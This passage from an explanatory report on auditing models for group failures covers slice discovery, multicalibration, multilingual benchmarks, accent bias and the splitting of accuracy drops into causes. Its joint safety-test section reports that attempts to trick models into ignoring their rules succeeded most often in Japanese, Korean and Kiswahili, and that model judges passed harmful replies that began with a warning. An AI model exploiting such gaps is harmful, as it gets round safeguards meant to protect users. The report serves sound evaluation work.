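| A0 | Men, high BMI | 89% | 90% | 5% |
| A6 | Unknown | 88% | 78% | 4% |

A5 had the lowest accuracy, but the model did no worse there than on its positive predictions in general. The group consists mainly of images in which the model predicted an enlarged heart, and the clustering algorithm takes those predictions as an input. Its accuracy is therefore roughly the share of its positive predictions that were right. The published error rates imply that this share was about 58% across the whole test set. Without the three groups that the study describes partly by their positive predictions (A5, A9 and A10), accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, a smaller spread than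 across the recorded groups.

The missed cases are better evidence of hidden failures. The model missed 90% of the enlarged hearts in A0 and 78% in A6, compared with 53% overall. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could assess patients with A0's characteristics instead of relying on the model. But the model missed 53% of enlarged hearts among people with a BMI over 40 and 52% among men, about the same as overall. The study doesn't report results for all men with a high BMI, so "men with a high BMI" may not accurately describe the patients for whom the model fails.

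The results for other groups had no adequate explanation. For instance, A4 and A14 had similar records, but the model caught 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. An expert would have to examine the images to find out why.

The team also tested whether a discovered group could help reduce bias. They retrained the model to improve its results on group A10, in which pacemakers were common, and evaluated it on pacemaker cases using labels that covered 200 test images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is only weak evidence that the group helped, because with so few images each figure has a standard error of at least three points, and the team reported no margin of error for the improvement.

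### Convincing descriptions can be wrong

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can look at a cluster of images and work out where a model fails. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Domino chose some of the sets, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot chose others, and the rest were random selections of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

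The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points below its usual level for that object. 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's sets were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

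Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a set's 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' sets. Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' sets.

The likely reason is that the algorithms look for errors and can pick an unrepresentative part of a group. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in any weather. Among 1,000 stop signs photographed in snow, it misses 100, and an algorithm might put 80 of those in one cluster. Anyone looking at it would see snow everywhere and conclude that snow was the problem. Measuring the error rate on a random sample of snowy photographs would correct the mistake, but interviews in *VibE* (2025) suggest that engineers seldom check such explanations before changing the model or its data.

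Clusters can also be hard to organise into sensible categories. Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) sorted the prompts from 135,634 comparisons of language models into 400 clusters, then had a language model group the clusters into broader categories. The categories were not always coherent, so the researchers added 10% of the categories by hand and moved 13% of the clusters to different ones.

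### Training a second model to predict the errors

A second model, the auditor, can search for failing groups by trying to predict the first one's errors. If it succeeds on new cases, the errors follow a pattern. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe the method:

1. Run the first model on labelled cases that played no part in its training.
2. Subtract each outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative) from the predicted probability. If the model gives a sick patient a 30% risk, the error is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.
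3. Train the auditor to predict these errors from the inputs. A small decision tree may be enough.
4. Run both models on fresh cases and calculate the average of (auditor's prediction × actual error). A value well above zero means that the auditor has found a real pattern.
5. Examine the cases for which the auditor predicts the largest errors.

A model satisfies multiaccuracy if no auditor of a chosen type can push that average above a small limit. The choice of auditor matters because a very flexible one can fit chance errors and a very simple one can miss real patterns.

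Kim and colleagues tried this on a model that guesses gender from photographs. They audited it with 855 of the parliamentarians' portraits from *Gender Shades*, without giving the auditor any information about race or skin tone. At first, the portraits with the largest predicted errors were of women. After one round of corrections, they were of darker-skinned women. On the other 415 portraits, the full set of corrections reduced the error rate from 39.8% to 12.5% for darker-skinned women and from 9.9% to 3.9% overall. The rate for men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%.

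### Multicalibration

Errors in a group can cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of a 200-person group a risk of 20% and the other half a risk of 60%, and 30 people in the first half and 50 in the second turn out positive. The average prediction and the actual rate are both 40%, so the group passes a test of multiaccuracy even though both scores are wrong.

Multicalibration is stricter. It requires the model to be calibrated within every group in a large family of groups:

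for every group and every score, share of members with that score who turn out positive ≈ the score

An auditor looking for violations can use the first model's score as an extra input. The auditor can then find a problem limited to, say, rural patients over 70 with scores between 20% and 30%.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration because a model that is calibrated within a few broad groups can still treat people in them unfairly. Suppose a community has 800 people with a 40% chance of repaying a loan and 200 with a 90% chance. A model that gives everyone the average, 50%, is calibrated for the community as a whole. But a bank that requires 70% would refuse everyone, including the 200 who would probably repay. If a simple rule based on the available data can identify those 200, and they are one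 of the groups for which the model must be calibrated, a multicalibrated model has to give them scores that average about 90%.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that Meta has applied to hundreds of models. Engineers often struggle to define the groups that need protection, so in this version they list only characteristics, such as age and country, and decision trees search for groups with poor calibration. The software corrects the scores, repeats the search, and stops when results on held-back data no longer improve. In Meta's tests, it reduced calibration error for 86% of 120 models.

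Simpler methods may sometimes be enough. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that, on some tasks, ordinary calibration gave better results across groups than reserving part of the data for a separate multicalibration step. A multicalibrated model can also miss more sick people in one group than in another, as can a model with ordinary calibration.

### Complaints and appeals

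All these searches compare predictions with recorded outcomes, except where a person reviews the cases. If the records are wrong in the same way as the model, as with the oximeter readings, the searches will miss the failure. Complaints can reveal such failures because they come from the people affected.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether any group is reporting more harm than its size would suggest. Their statistical method allows for repeated checks as reports arrive. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem.

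The results depend on who complains. If a group makes up 10% of users but 25% of complainants, its members are three times as likely as other users to complain. They might suffer three times as much harm, or they might suffer the same amount and be three times as willing to report it. If they are only half as willing as others to report harm, they suffer six times as much.

Free-text reports may also describe a problem that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes SCRIBE, a system that clusters clinicians' feedback to look for errors that could affect patient safety.

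A successful appeal, unlike a complaint alone, adds a corrected decision to the record. If caseworkers reverse 60% of the appeals from one region and 20% of those from elsewhere, testers have a reason to examine that region's other cases. But people can appeal only decisions they know about, and they rarely challenge ones that seem to favour them. A patient whom a model wrongly declares healthy has no reason to object until symptoms appear, so the model may miss many cases even if nobody appeals.

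## Testing language and speech models across languages and countries

A hospital can check a model that predicts one disease against later diagnoses. A language model answers questions on almost any subject in dozens of languages, so testers have to decide what to ask it, and their choice affects which languages and countries seem badly served. There are three common designs:

| Design | Example | What a gap is meant to show | What else can cause it |
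|---|---|---|---|
| Translate one set of questions | An American exam in English and Swahili | The model is weaker in Swahili | Bad translation, foreign subject matter |
| Write questions in each country | A Kenyan exam and a French exam | The model knows less of what Kenyans need | One exam is harder |
| Ask one question about many countries | Unemployment in Kenya and in France | The model knows less about Kenya | The answer is harder to guess for one country |

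Some gaps are likely with any design, because the amount of training text varies greatly between languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

### Translated questions

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English, covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Developers often machine-translate it to test models in other languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) produced a more careful version, *Global MMLU*, in 42 languages. They started with Google Translate, then had native speakers correct some of the translations. Professionals who checked the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions edited an average of 789 questions per language.

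For 16 languages, nobody corrected the machine translation. These include eight of the 13 languages the researchers class as low-resource, such as Hausa and Somali, but only three of the 18 high-resource ones. A low score in Hausa could therefore mean that the model is poor at Hausa, that the questions are badly translated, or both.

On questions that need no cultural knowledge, the standard deviation of accuracy between languages averaged 3.2 points for high-resource languages and 6.4 for low-resource ones. Uneven translation quality and uneven model ability would both increase that spread, so it is unclear from the scores how much each contributed.

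### Culture-bound questions and model rankings

Even a perfect translation of a benchmark keeps the original subject matter. MMLU includes exams in American history, accounting and law, which are of limited use to someone who wants advice in Telugu.

To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues recruited 200 reviewers to label a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. They classed a question as culture-bound if at least half of its reviewers said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. 792 questions, or 28%, met this threshold. Of those that reviewers tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned the West, usually the United States.

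Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample and on each part of it. When only the culture-neutral questions were used, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank from the whole-sample ranking, by a total of 3.7 places. When only the culture-bound questions were used, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places. Most of the models that changed rank therefore moved only one place. The researchers conclude that culture-bound questions distort rankings, and they recommend reporting results for the two kinds of question separately.

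Some of the extra movement in the rankings would occur even if culture had no effect. Culture-neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking that uses only them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The culture-bound part is also smaller, so its results are noisier. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points on the 792 culture-bound questions and 1.0 point on the 2,058 culture-neutral ones.

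The subjects differ too:

| Subject area | Share of culture-bound questions | Share of culture-neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Other | 8.1% | 1.8% |

A model that is good at philosophy and bad at mathematics would rise in the ranking on culture-bound questions for that reason alone. Comparing equal numbers of culture-bound and other questions within each subject would better isolate the effect of culture.

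In the full test, models did better on the culture-bound questions than on the others, apparently because the culture-bound questions leaned towards the humanities, which models found easier than science and medicine. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, they did worse on the culture-bound ones.

The 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. The labels are still useful because they describe the questions and so apply to any model.

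### Comparing languages when the tests differ

Questions written in each country avoid translation errors and can cover what people there need to know. But nobody knows whether two countries' questions are equally hard. If a model scores 80% on one country's nursing exam and 70% on another's, it may know the material for both exams equally well.

Human results can help interpret the model's scores. If candidates average 75% on the first exam and 55% on the second, the model is 5 points above them in the first country and 15 points above them in the second, even though its own score was lower there. This comparison assumes that the two groups of candidates are about equally good, which is unlikely if only one country screens people before they sit the exam.

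Testers can also add shared questions, carefully translated, to both tests. If the model does equally well on these in both languages, weak language skills are unlikely to explain a lower score on the local questions. That leaves a harder exam or poorer knowledge of the country as possible explanations. The statistical adjustment that moved Haitian Creole down the rankings also requires this kind of overlap, because it can separate the effect of a language from that of a task only if several languages share the task.

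Another approach is to compare models only within each language. Gosai, Gu and colleagues did this in *Voice Showdown* for 11 voice models in more than 60 languages. Users talked to two models without knowing which was which and chose the better reply. People in different countries ask different things and may judge by different standards, but in each conversation both models get the same request from the same user. The best models led in a wide range of languages. GPT Realtime 1.5 often replied in the wrong language because it misunderstood short, noisy recordings.

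Testers can then check whether the models' ranking is the same on a second set of data. *VIBE*, a 2026 test of accent bias in voice models (unrelated to the *VibE* study of engineers described earlier), used two collections of recordings with different speakers and sentences. The researchers ranked the models from most to least biased in each collection, rather than comparing the size of the bias between collections. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Although the second collection had only 24 speakers, this is good evidence about which models treat accents most unequally, but it doesn't show which accents fare worst.

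### One question about many countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics about each of roughly 200 countries, including population, unemployment and access to electricity. They measured the error in each answer as:

error = |model's answer − true figure| ÷ the larger of the two

If a country has 25 million people and the model answers 20 million, the error is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20. The error is always between 0 and 1, so the researchers could average it over statistics with different units.

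| Countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income | 0.346 |
| Low-income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the largest all had low incomes. Errors were almost three times as large in the low-income group.

Comparing the best and worst regions exaggerates a gap, so Moayeri and colleagues checked how large a gap would arise by chance. They randomly assigned countries to seven groups ten times and measured the gap between the best and worst groups each time. For nearly all the models, the gap between real regions was far larger.

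But the same question can be harder for one country than for another. A model that answered "100%" to every question about access to electricity would make no error for Germany and an error of 0.50 for a country where half the people have it. Questions about maternal mortality would instead be easier for poor countries, because a mistake of two deaths per 100,000 births is a much smaller fraction of a high rate than of a low one. The order of the income groups was nearly the same for all 11 statistics, so these differences in difficulty probably don't explain the whole gap.

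The researchers also discarded the 11% of questions for which they could not extract a number, usually because the model had not given a usable one. If models failed more often to answer questions about some regions, the averages would not show it.

A lack of published figures can't be the whole explanation either, since the World Bank publishes these statistics for every country. Some answers cited the World Bank as their source, but answers that cited a source were no more accurate than the rest. The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank had an average error of 0.465. Errors were only weakly related to a country's population or the size of its economy, and somewhat more strongly related to output per worker.

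The gap between income groups narrowed most when a model could search the internet. With search, the average error of Cohere's Command model fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would produce. All 20 models date from 2023, and this result suggests that a current model that searches before answering would have a much smaller gap on such questions. Searching wouldn't help with facts that nobody has put online. The test also measures knowledge about countries, not how well a model serves the people who live in them, who may ask in another language.

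### A joint safety test in ten languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses English. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested whether these safeguards also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download.

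The test followed these steps:

1. The institutes selected 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.
2. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using people and software, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
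3. Singapore's institute ran both models on the prompts.
4. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
5. People who knew the language made the same judgements, and their verdict decided the published score.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model was which. Results were slightly worse than in English for most languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text. All were within about 10% to 15% of the English result.

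With 699 prompts in each of two languages and acceptance rates around 80%, the margin of error for the difference is about four points. Chance could therefore explain a gap of two or three points but is unlikely to explain one of ten. The margin is wider for a single kind of harm, since most kinds had only 100 prompts.

Differences were larger for particular languages and kinds of harm than on average. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model, where only about half of the responses in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

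The apparently good result for Cantonese can't be compared with another language's average over all five kinds of harm, because the Canadian team translated only 148 prompts, on privacy and intellectual property. The team also left out the attempts to trick the model, which caused most trouble elsewhere.

Translation caused problems here as well. One Telugu prompt was about the family of a man in Yokohama, and the model replied with nonsense in a mixture of Telugu and English. Such a reply harms nobody, so it would be recorded as safe in a simple count of harmful responses. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for some of these cases.

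Laws also differ between countries. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested only two models, mostly ran each prompt once, and had few reviewers for most languages. They also combined the developer's instructions and the user's request in a single message, whereas real products usually keep them separate. This may have made it harder for the models to tell which instructions took priority.

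### Model judges outside English

Paying people to read thousands of answers in ten languages is expensive, so testers often ask another language model to grade them. The joint exercise shows how risky this can be. In six of the ten languages, the model judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of responses:

| Language | Disagreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
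| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

In Japanese, the judge's disagreement with people was larger than the safety gap that the institutes were trying to measure.

The disagreement rates also make the judge look better than it was. Averaged over both models, about 79% of responses were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with the reviewers only about 21% of the time, close to the Japanese figure, while catching no harmful responses. Testers should report how many unacceptable responses the judge accepts in each language.

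The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information. Politeness customs can also confuse a judge. Models tended to avoid a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a judge that looks for explicit refusals would miss the indirect ones.

Errors like these can create or hide a gap between languages. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are acceptable in both English and Telugu. The judge accepts 98% of the acceptable responses in either language, but it wrongly accepts 10% of the unacceptable ones in English and 60% in Telugu. The judge would then report:

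English: (0.80 × 98%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 80.4%

Telugu: (0.80 × 98%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 90.4%

Telugu would seem ten points safer when there is no difference. If people have graded a random sample of responses in each language, testers can estimate the judge's two acceptance rates and correct its result:

true rate = (judge's reported rate − share of unacceptable responses it accepts) ÷ (share of acceptable responses it accepts − share of unacceptable responses it accepts)

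For Telugu, this gives (90.4% − 60%) ÷ (98% − 60%) = 80%. The correction needs enough human-graded examples of unacceptable responses. With only 20, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points, and the corrected figure would be almost useless.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes changed their method for a later test. That test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, in English and eight other languages. The 158 tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Kenya wrote ten of them for the test. The institutes used two judges instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task. They also recorded whether each agent kept to the right language, made sense or invented facts, which helps distinguish an unsafe agent from one that doesn't understand.

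The new scoring also has weaknesses. Human reviewers could see the judges' verdicts before giving their own, which probably makes them agree with the judges more often than they otherwise would. When the institutes calculate an agent's pass rate, they include cases that reviewers could not assess in the total, so a technical failure in one language lowers the agent's safety score in that language.

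### Accents and dialects

Voice models may also mishear a speaker or treat the same words differently depending on who says them. Researchers can isolate the effect of the voice by using recordings of different people saying the same words, as in the Stanford comparison of speech recognition.

A University of Washington study examined models from Google and OpenAI that scored interviews and tests. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias*, for the news site GeekWire, that the models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers for the same words. An employer who used such scores to choose whom to interview next would reject some people because of their accents.

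The right correction depends on why a model scores lower on speech than on text. To find out, testers can give the model the script, then its own transcript of the recording, and finally the recording itself. Suppose it scores 80, 78 and 72. The two-point drop from script to transcript comes from mishearing, and better speech recognition could remove it. The other six points are lost to something else in the recording, such as accent, pace or sound quality, and better transcription would not help.

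Accents can also affect the advice people receive. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), three voice models answered the same spoken requests in six accents. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to a southern British accent and its least helpful to an eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points. The largest difference for Qwen3-Omni, the best model overall, was 0.14 points. The replies were almost always equally polite, so a test of politeness alone would have missed the problem.

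The result also depended on the judging method. A model judge produced those helpfulness scores, but when it picked the best and worst reply from a group instead, it showed no significant preference for any accent over mainstream American English. The 18 human raters were more sensitive to the differences than the model judge was.

*VIBE* found the most accent bias in tasks where users asked for advice and the least in reviews of job candidates. On the second set of recordings, its measure of how much a model's answers vary with the speaker's accent averaged 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. A voice model that passes a test on one task may therefore still treat accents unequally on another. The low figure for candidate reviews is consistent with the University of Washington result, because even a small effect on scores can change who passes.

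Multiple-choice questions may show little of this. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) describes a spoken version of the smaller Global-MMLU test. The better of two Voxtral models, from the French company Mistral, answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of the English questions correctly across male and female American, British and Indian voices. With 400 questions, differences that small could be due to chance. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 5.25 percentage points, so a tester who used a different order for each accent could have mistaken this effect for accent bias. Across nine models, the language of the question mattered more than the speaker's accent or sex.

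*AHELM* (2025) compared 14 audio models, and the one that came top transcribed some groups of speakers less accurately than others.

Public tests are slowly adding more accents. In November 2026, a speech recognition leaderboard added recordings of Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). A few months earlier, it had added private recordings in five accents. Keeping recordings private makes it harder for developers to train on them, as they may have done with the parliamentarians' portraits.

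Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada found that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). This matters when a model screens job applications or grades essays.

Testers can use the same method when users describe themselves. They ask a model the same question several times, changing only a sentence about the user's country or education, such as "I left school at 14". They then compare how often the model answers correctly and how often it refuses. They have to grade facts separately from style, because a simpler explanation may be what the user needs, but a wrong or missing fact doesn't help any user.

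### The New Delhi commitments

AI companies publicly promised to do more of this testing in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments at a summit on 19 February 2026, as ThePrint reported in *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

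Under one of the two commitments, companies will share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", covers cultural inclusion and safety testing in more languages, according to DGA Group, a consultancy.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it, but note that it isn't binding. A company could machine-translate an English benchmark, have a model grade the answers in every language, and call this a multilingual evaluation. Outsiders could judge the test's quality only if the company published the results for each language, the number of questions, who checked the translations, and how often human reviewers agreed with the model's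 grades.

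## Tracing a gap to its cause

A model may do worse on one group because it is faulty or because that group's cases are harder. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong, which would make the measured gap unreliable. Testers need to know which of these is true before anyone changes the model or reviews past decisions, and they can learn a lot by comparing similar cases across groups.

### Comparing similar cases

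Even the best possible model can score differently on two groups, as it did with the patients of the general practice and the specialist clinic. Equal scores can also hide a fault. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual results for each group:

adjusted gap = group's score − population's score after reweighting to the group's mix of cases

Suppose a model is right on 95% of simple cases and 75% of complicated ones. In the whole population, 80% of cases are simple, so overall accuracy is 91%. Two groups have a different mix:

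| | Share of simple cases | Group's accuracy | Population's accuracy with the group's mix | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Group B | 90% | 91% | 93% | −2 points |

Group A scores ten points below the population only because it has more complicated cases. Group B scores two points below the 93% expected for a group with so many simple cases, but an ordinary comparison would miss this because its score matches the population's 91%.

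Real cases rarely fall into two distinct types, so testers train a second model to estimate, from each person's inputs, the probability that the person belongs to the group. They use these probabilities as weights when calculating the population's score, so someone with an 80% chance of belonging to the group counts four times as much as someone with a 20% chance.

Testers can also match cases on something other than the inputs, and each choice tests a different explanation:

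| Cases matched on | What an adjusted gap near zero suggests |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The same inputs imply the same risk in every group |
| Actual outcome | Cases with the outcome look the same in every group, and so do cases without it |
| Model's score | A given score means the same risk in every group |

The explanations for inputs and outcomes apply to models that don't use group membership as an input.

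Pfohl and colleagues checked the method with simulations in which they had set the differences between groups. In each of seven settings, they trained models on 50,000 artificial cases and tested them on 20,000. The results agreed with the theory. Matching on inputs explained the gap when groups differed only in their mix of cases, but generally not when the same inputs implied different risks across groups. Matching on outcomes explained it only when the groups differed solely in how common the outcome was and the model didn't use group membership.

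They then applied the method to census records from California. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether someone with a low income had public health insurance. For income, differences in inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. For insurance, differences in inputs generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same inputs had different chances of being insured depending on their group, so the inputs must have left out something relevant.

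The income model was also poorly calibrated for the "Other" category, which included Native Americans and Pacific Islanders and made up less than 1% of the records. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs didn't correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the group may have been too small to influence the model trained on all groups together. Nobody knows the true causes of the gaps in the census data, so only the simulations show whether the method identifies the causes correctly.

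### When the comparison misleads

A poorly trained model can have an adjusted gap of zero. Suppose better training could raise accuracy on complicated cases from 75% to 90%. This would raise accuracy by 10.5 points for group A and only 3 for the population, because group A has far more complicated cases. Group A's adjusted gap is currently zero, though, because the model is just as inaccurate on everyone else's complicated cases.

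The comparison also fails if people's inputs almost reveal their group. The second model then gives nearly all the weight to the group's own members, so testers compare the group with itself and find no gap, whatever the real cause. A milder version of this problem occurs with any large group. White people accounted for 43% of the income records, so comparing them with the population partly meant comparing them with themselves.

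Selection bias is harder to detect. In one simulation, the training data included 80% of the negative cases from both groups, but only 50% of the positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. This changes the odds that a model learns:

odds in the data = true odds × (share of positive cases included ÷ share of negative cases included)

If two people, one from each group, both have a true risk of 50%, a model that uses group membership and fits the data perfectly would give one a risk of 38% and the other 24%. Both scores would look correct in the data, and matching on scores would not reveal the problem. Testers could discover it only by finding out how cases got into the data.

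### Splitting a drop into parts

Reweighting can also help explain why a model does worse in a new country. Suppose a model has these results at home and abroad:

| | Urban: share of cases | Urban: accuracy | Rural: share of cases | Rural: accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 80% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Abroad | 40% | 93% | 60% | 60% | 73.2% |

The model loses 16.8 points. To split this drop, testers calculate how the model would do with the foreign mix of cases if it were as accurate on each type as it is at home:

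(0.40 × 95%) + (0.60 × 70%) = 80%

Of the 16.8-point drop in accuracy, 10 points (from 90% to 80%) come from the different mix of cases. The other 6.8 points (from 80% to 73.2%) come from worse performance on cases of the same type. A developer who restored the model's home accuracy on both types of case would recover only those 6.8 points.

"Like cases" are alike only in the ways testers recorded. If rural patients are older abroad than at home, and the model does worse on older patients, some of the 6.8 points also come from the mix of patients. Splitting the cases by age as well would show this.

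The calculation also needs the model's home accuracy on every type of case it meets abroad, and some types may not exist at home. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing accuracy on a shared mix, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both places:

weight of a type of case ∝ (home share × foreign share) ÷ (home share + foreign share)

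In the example, the shared mix is 64% urban and 36% rural. The drop now has three parts:

| Mix of cases | Accuracy on each type | Overall accuracy | Points lost | What a large loss at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 90.0% | | |
| Shared | Home | 86.0% | 4.0 | More cases of a kind that was already difficult at home |
| Shared | Abroad | 81.1% | 4.9 | The same inputs now go with different outcomes |
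| Abroad | Abroad | 73.2% | 7.9 | Poor performance on cases that are rare at home |

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to worse performance on similar cases. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The method had identified the right kind of problem, but an analyst who didn't know what was missing would still have had to work out that it was education.

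In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to cases that were rare or absent in training, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, more of the drop came from cases the data already covered. Giving those cases more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

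Reducing one part of a drop in accuracy can increase another. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that trains a model to represent older and newer satellite images in nearly indistinguishable ways. It reduced the part of the drop that came from the mix of images but increased the part that occurred on similar images, and the model was no more accurate on the newer images than one trained normally.

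### Dividing a drop among several causes

The two-part split depends on the order of the calculation. If testers change the accuracy first and keep the home mix, they get:

(0.80 × 93%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 86.4%

Worse performance now accounts for only 3.6 points and the mix for 13.2. Either order of calculation is valid, but they give different splits because the two causes reinforce each other. The model is much worse at rural cases abroad, where there are also more of them.

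Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove the need to choose. They give each cause its average contribution over all possible orders:

| Method | Points lost to the mix | Points lost to worse performance on like cases |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Change the accuracy first | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Shapley values | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Shared mix (Cai and colleagues) | 11.9 | 4.9 |

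All four methods attribute most of the drop to the mix, but reporting only one of these figures would overstate the precision of the estimate.

Shapley values can divide a drop in performance among many causes by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Three causes have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually estimates the average when there are many. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to measure how much a change in each variable, such as patients' ages or vital signs, contributes to a drop.

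The method requires a diagram of which variables influence which, because the data alone may not show this. Suppose an input and the outcome both become more common. The input may cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, or the outcome may cause the input, as lung disease causes coughing. The model's performance could fall by the same amount in both cases, but the change began with the input in the first and with the outcome in the second.

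Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They measured performance with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or about 30%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap by 37%. This supports the attribution, although the researchers had created much of the age difference and supplied the diagram themselves.

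They also studied models that detect tumours in microscope images from five hospitals. Most of the loss in performance between hospitals came from differences in the images, and less came from changes in how an image related to the diagnosis. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), however, cites evidence that a changed link between inputs and outcomes was the main cause of performance loss in a wide range of real examples.

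These methods need outcomes from the new setting, which may not be known for months or years. *ShapShift* (2026) instead uses Shapley values to explain changes in the model's predictions, since predictions are available immediately. But a change in predictions may be a correct response to a different population, so it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

### Finding the input that changed

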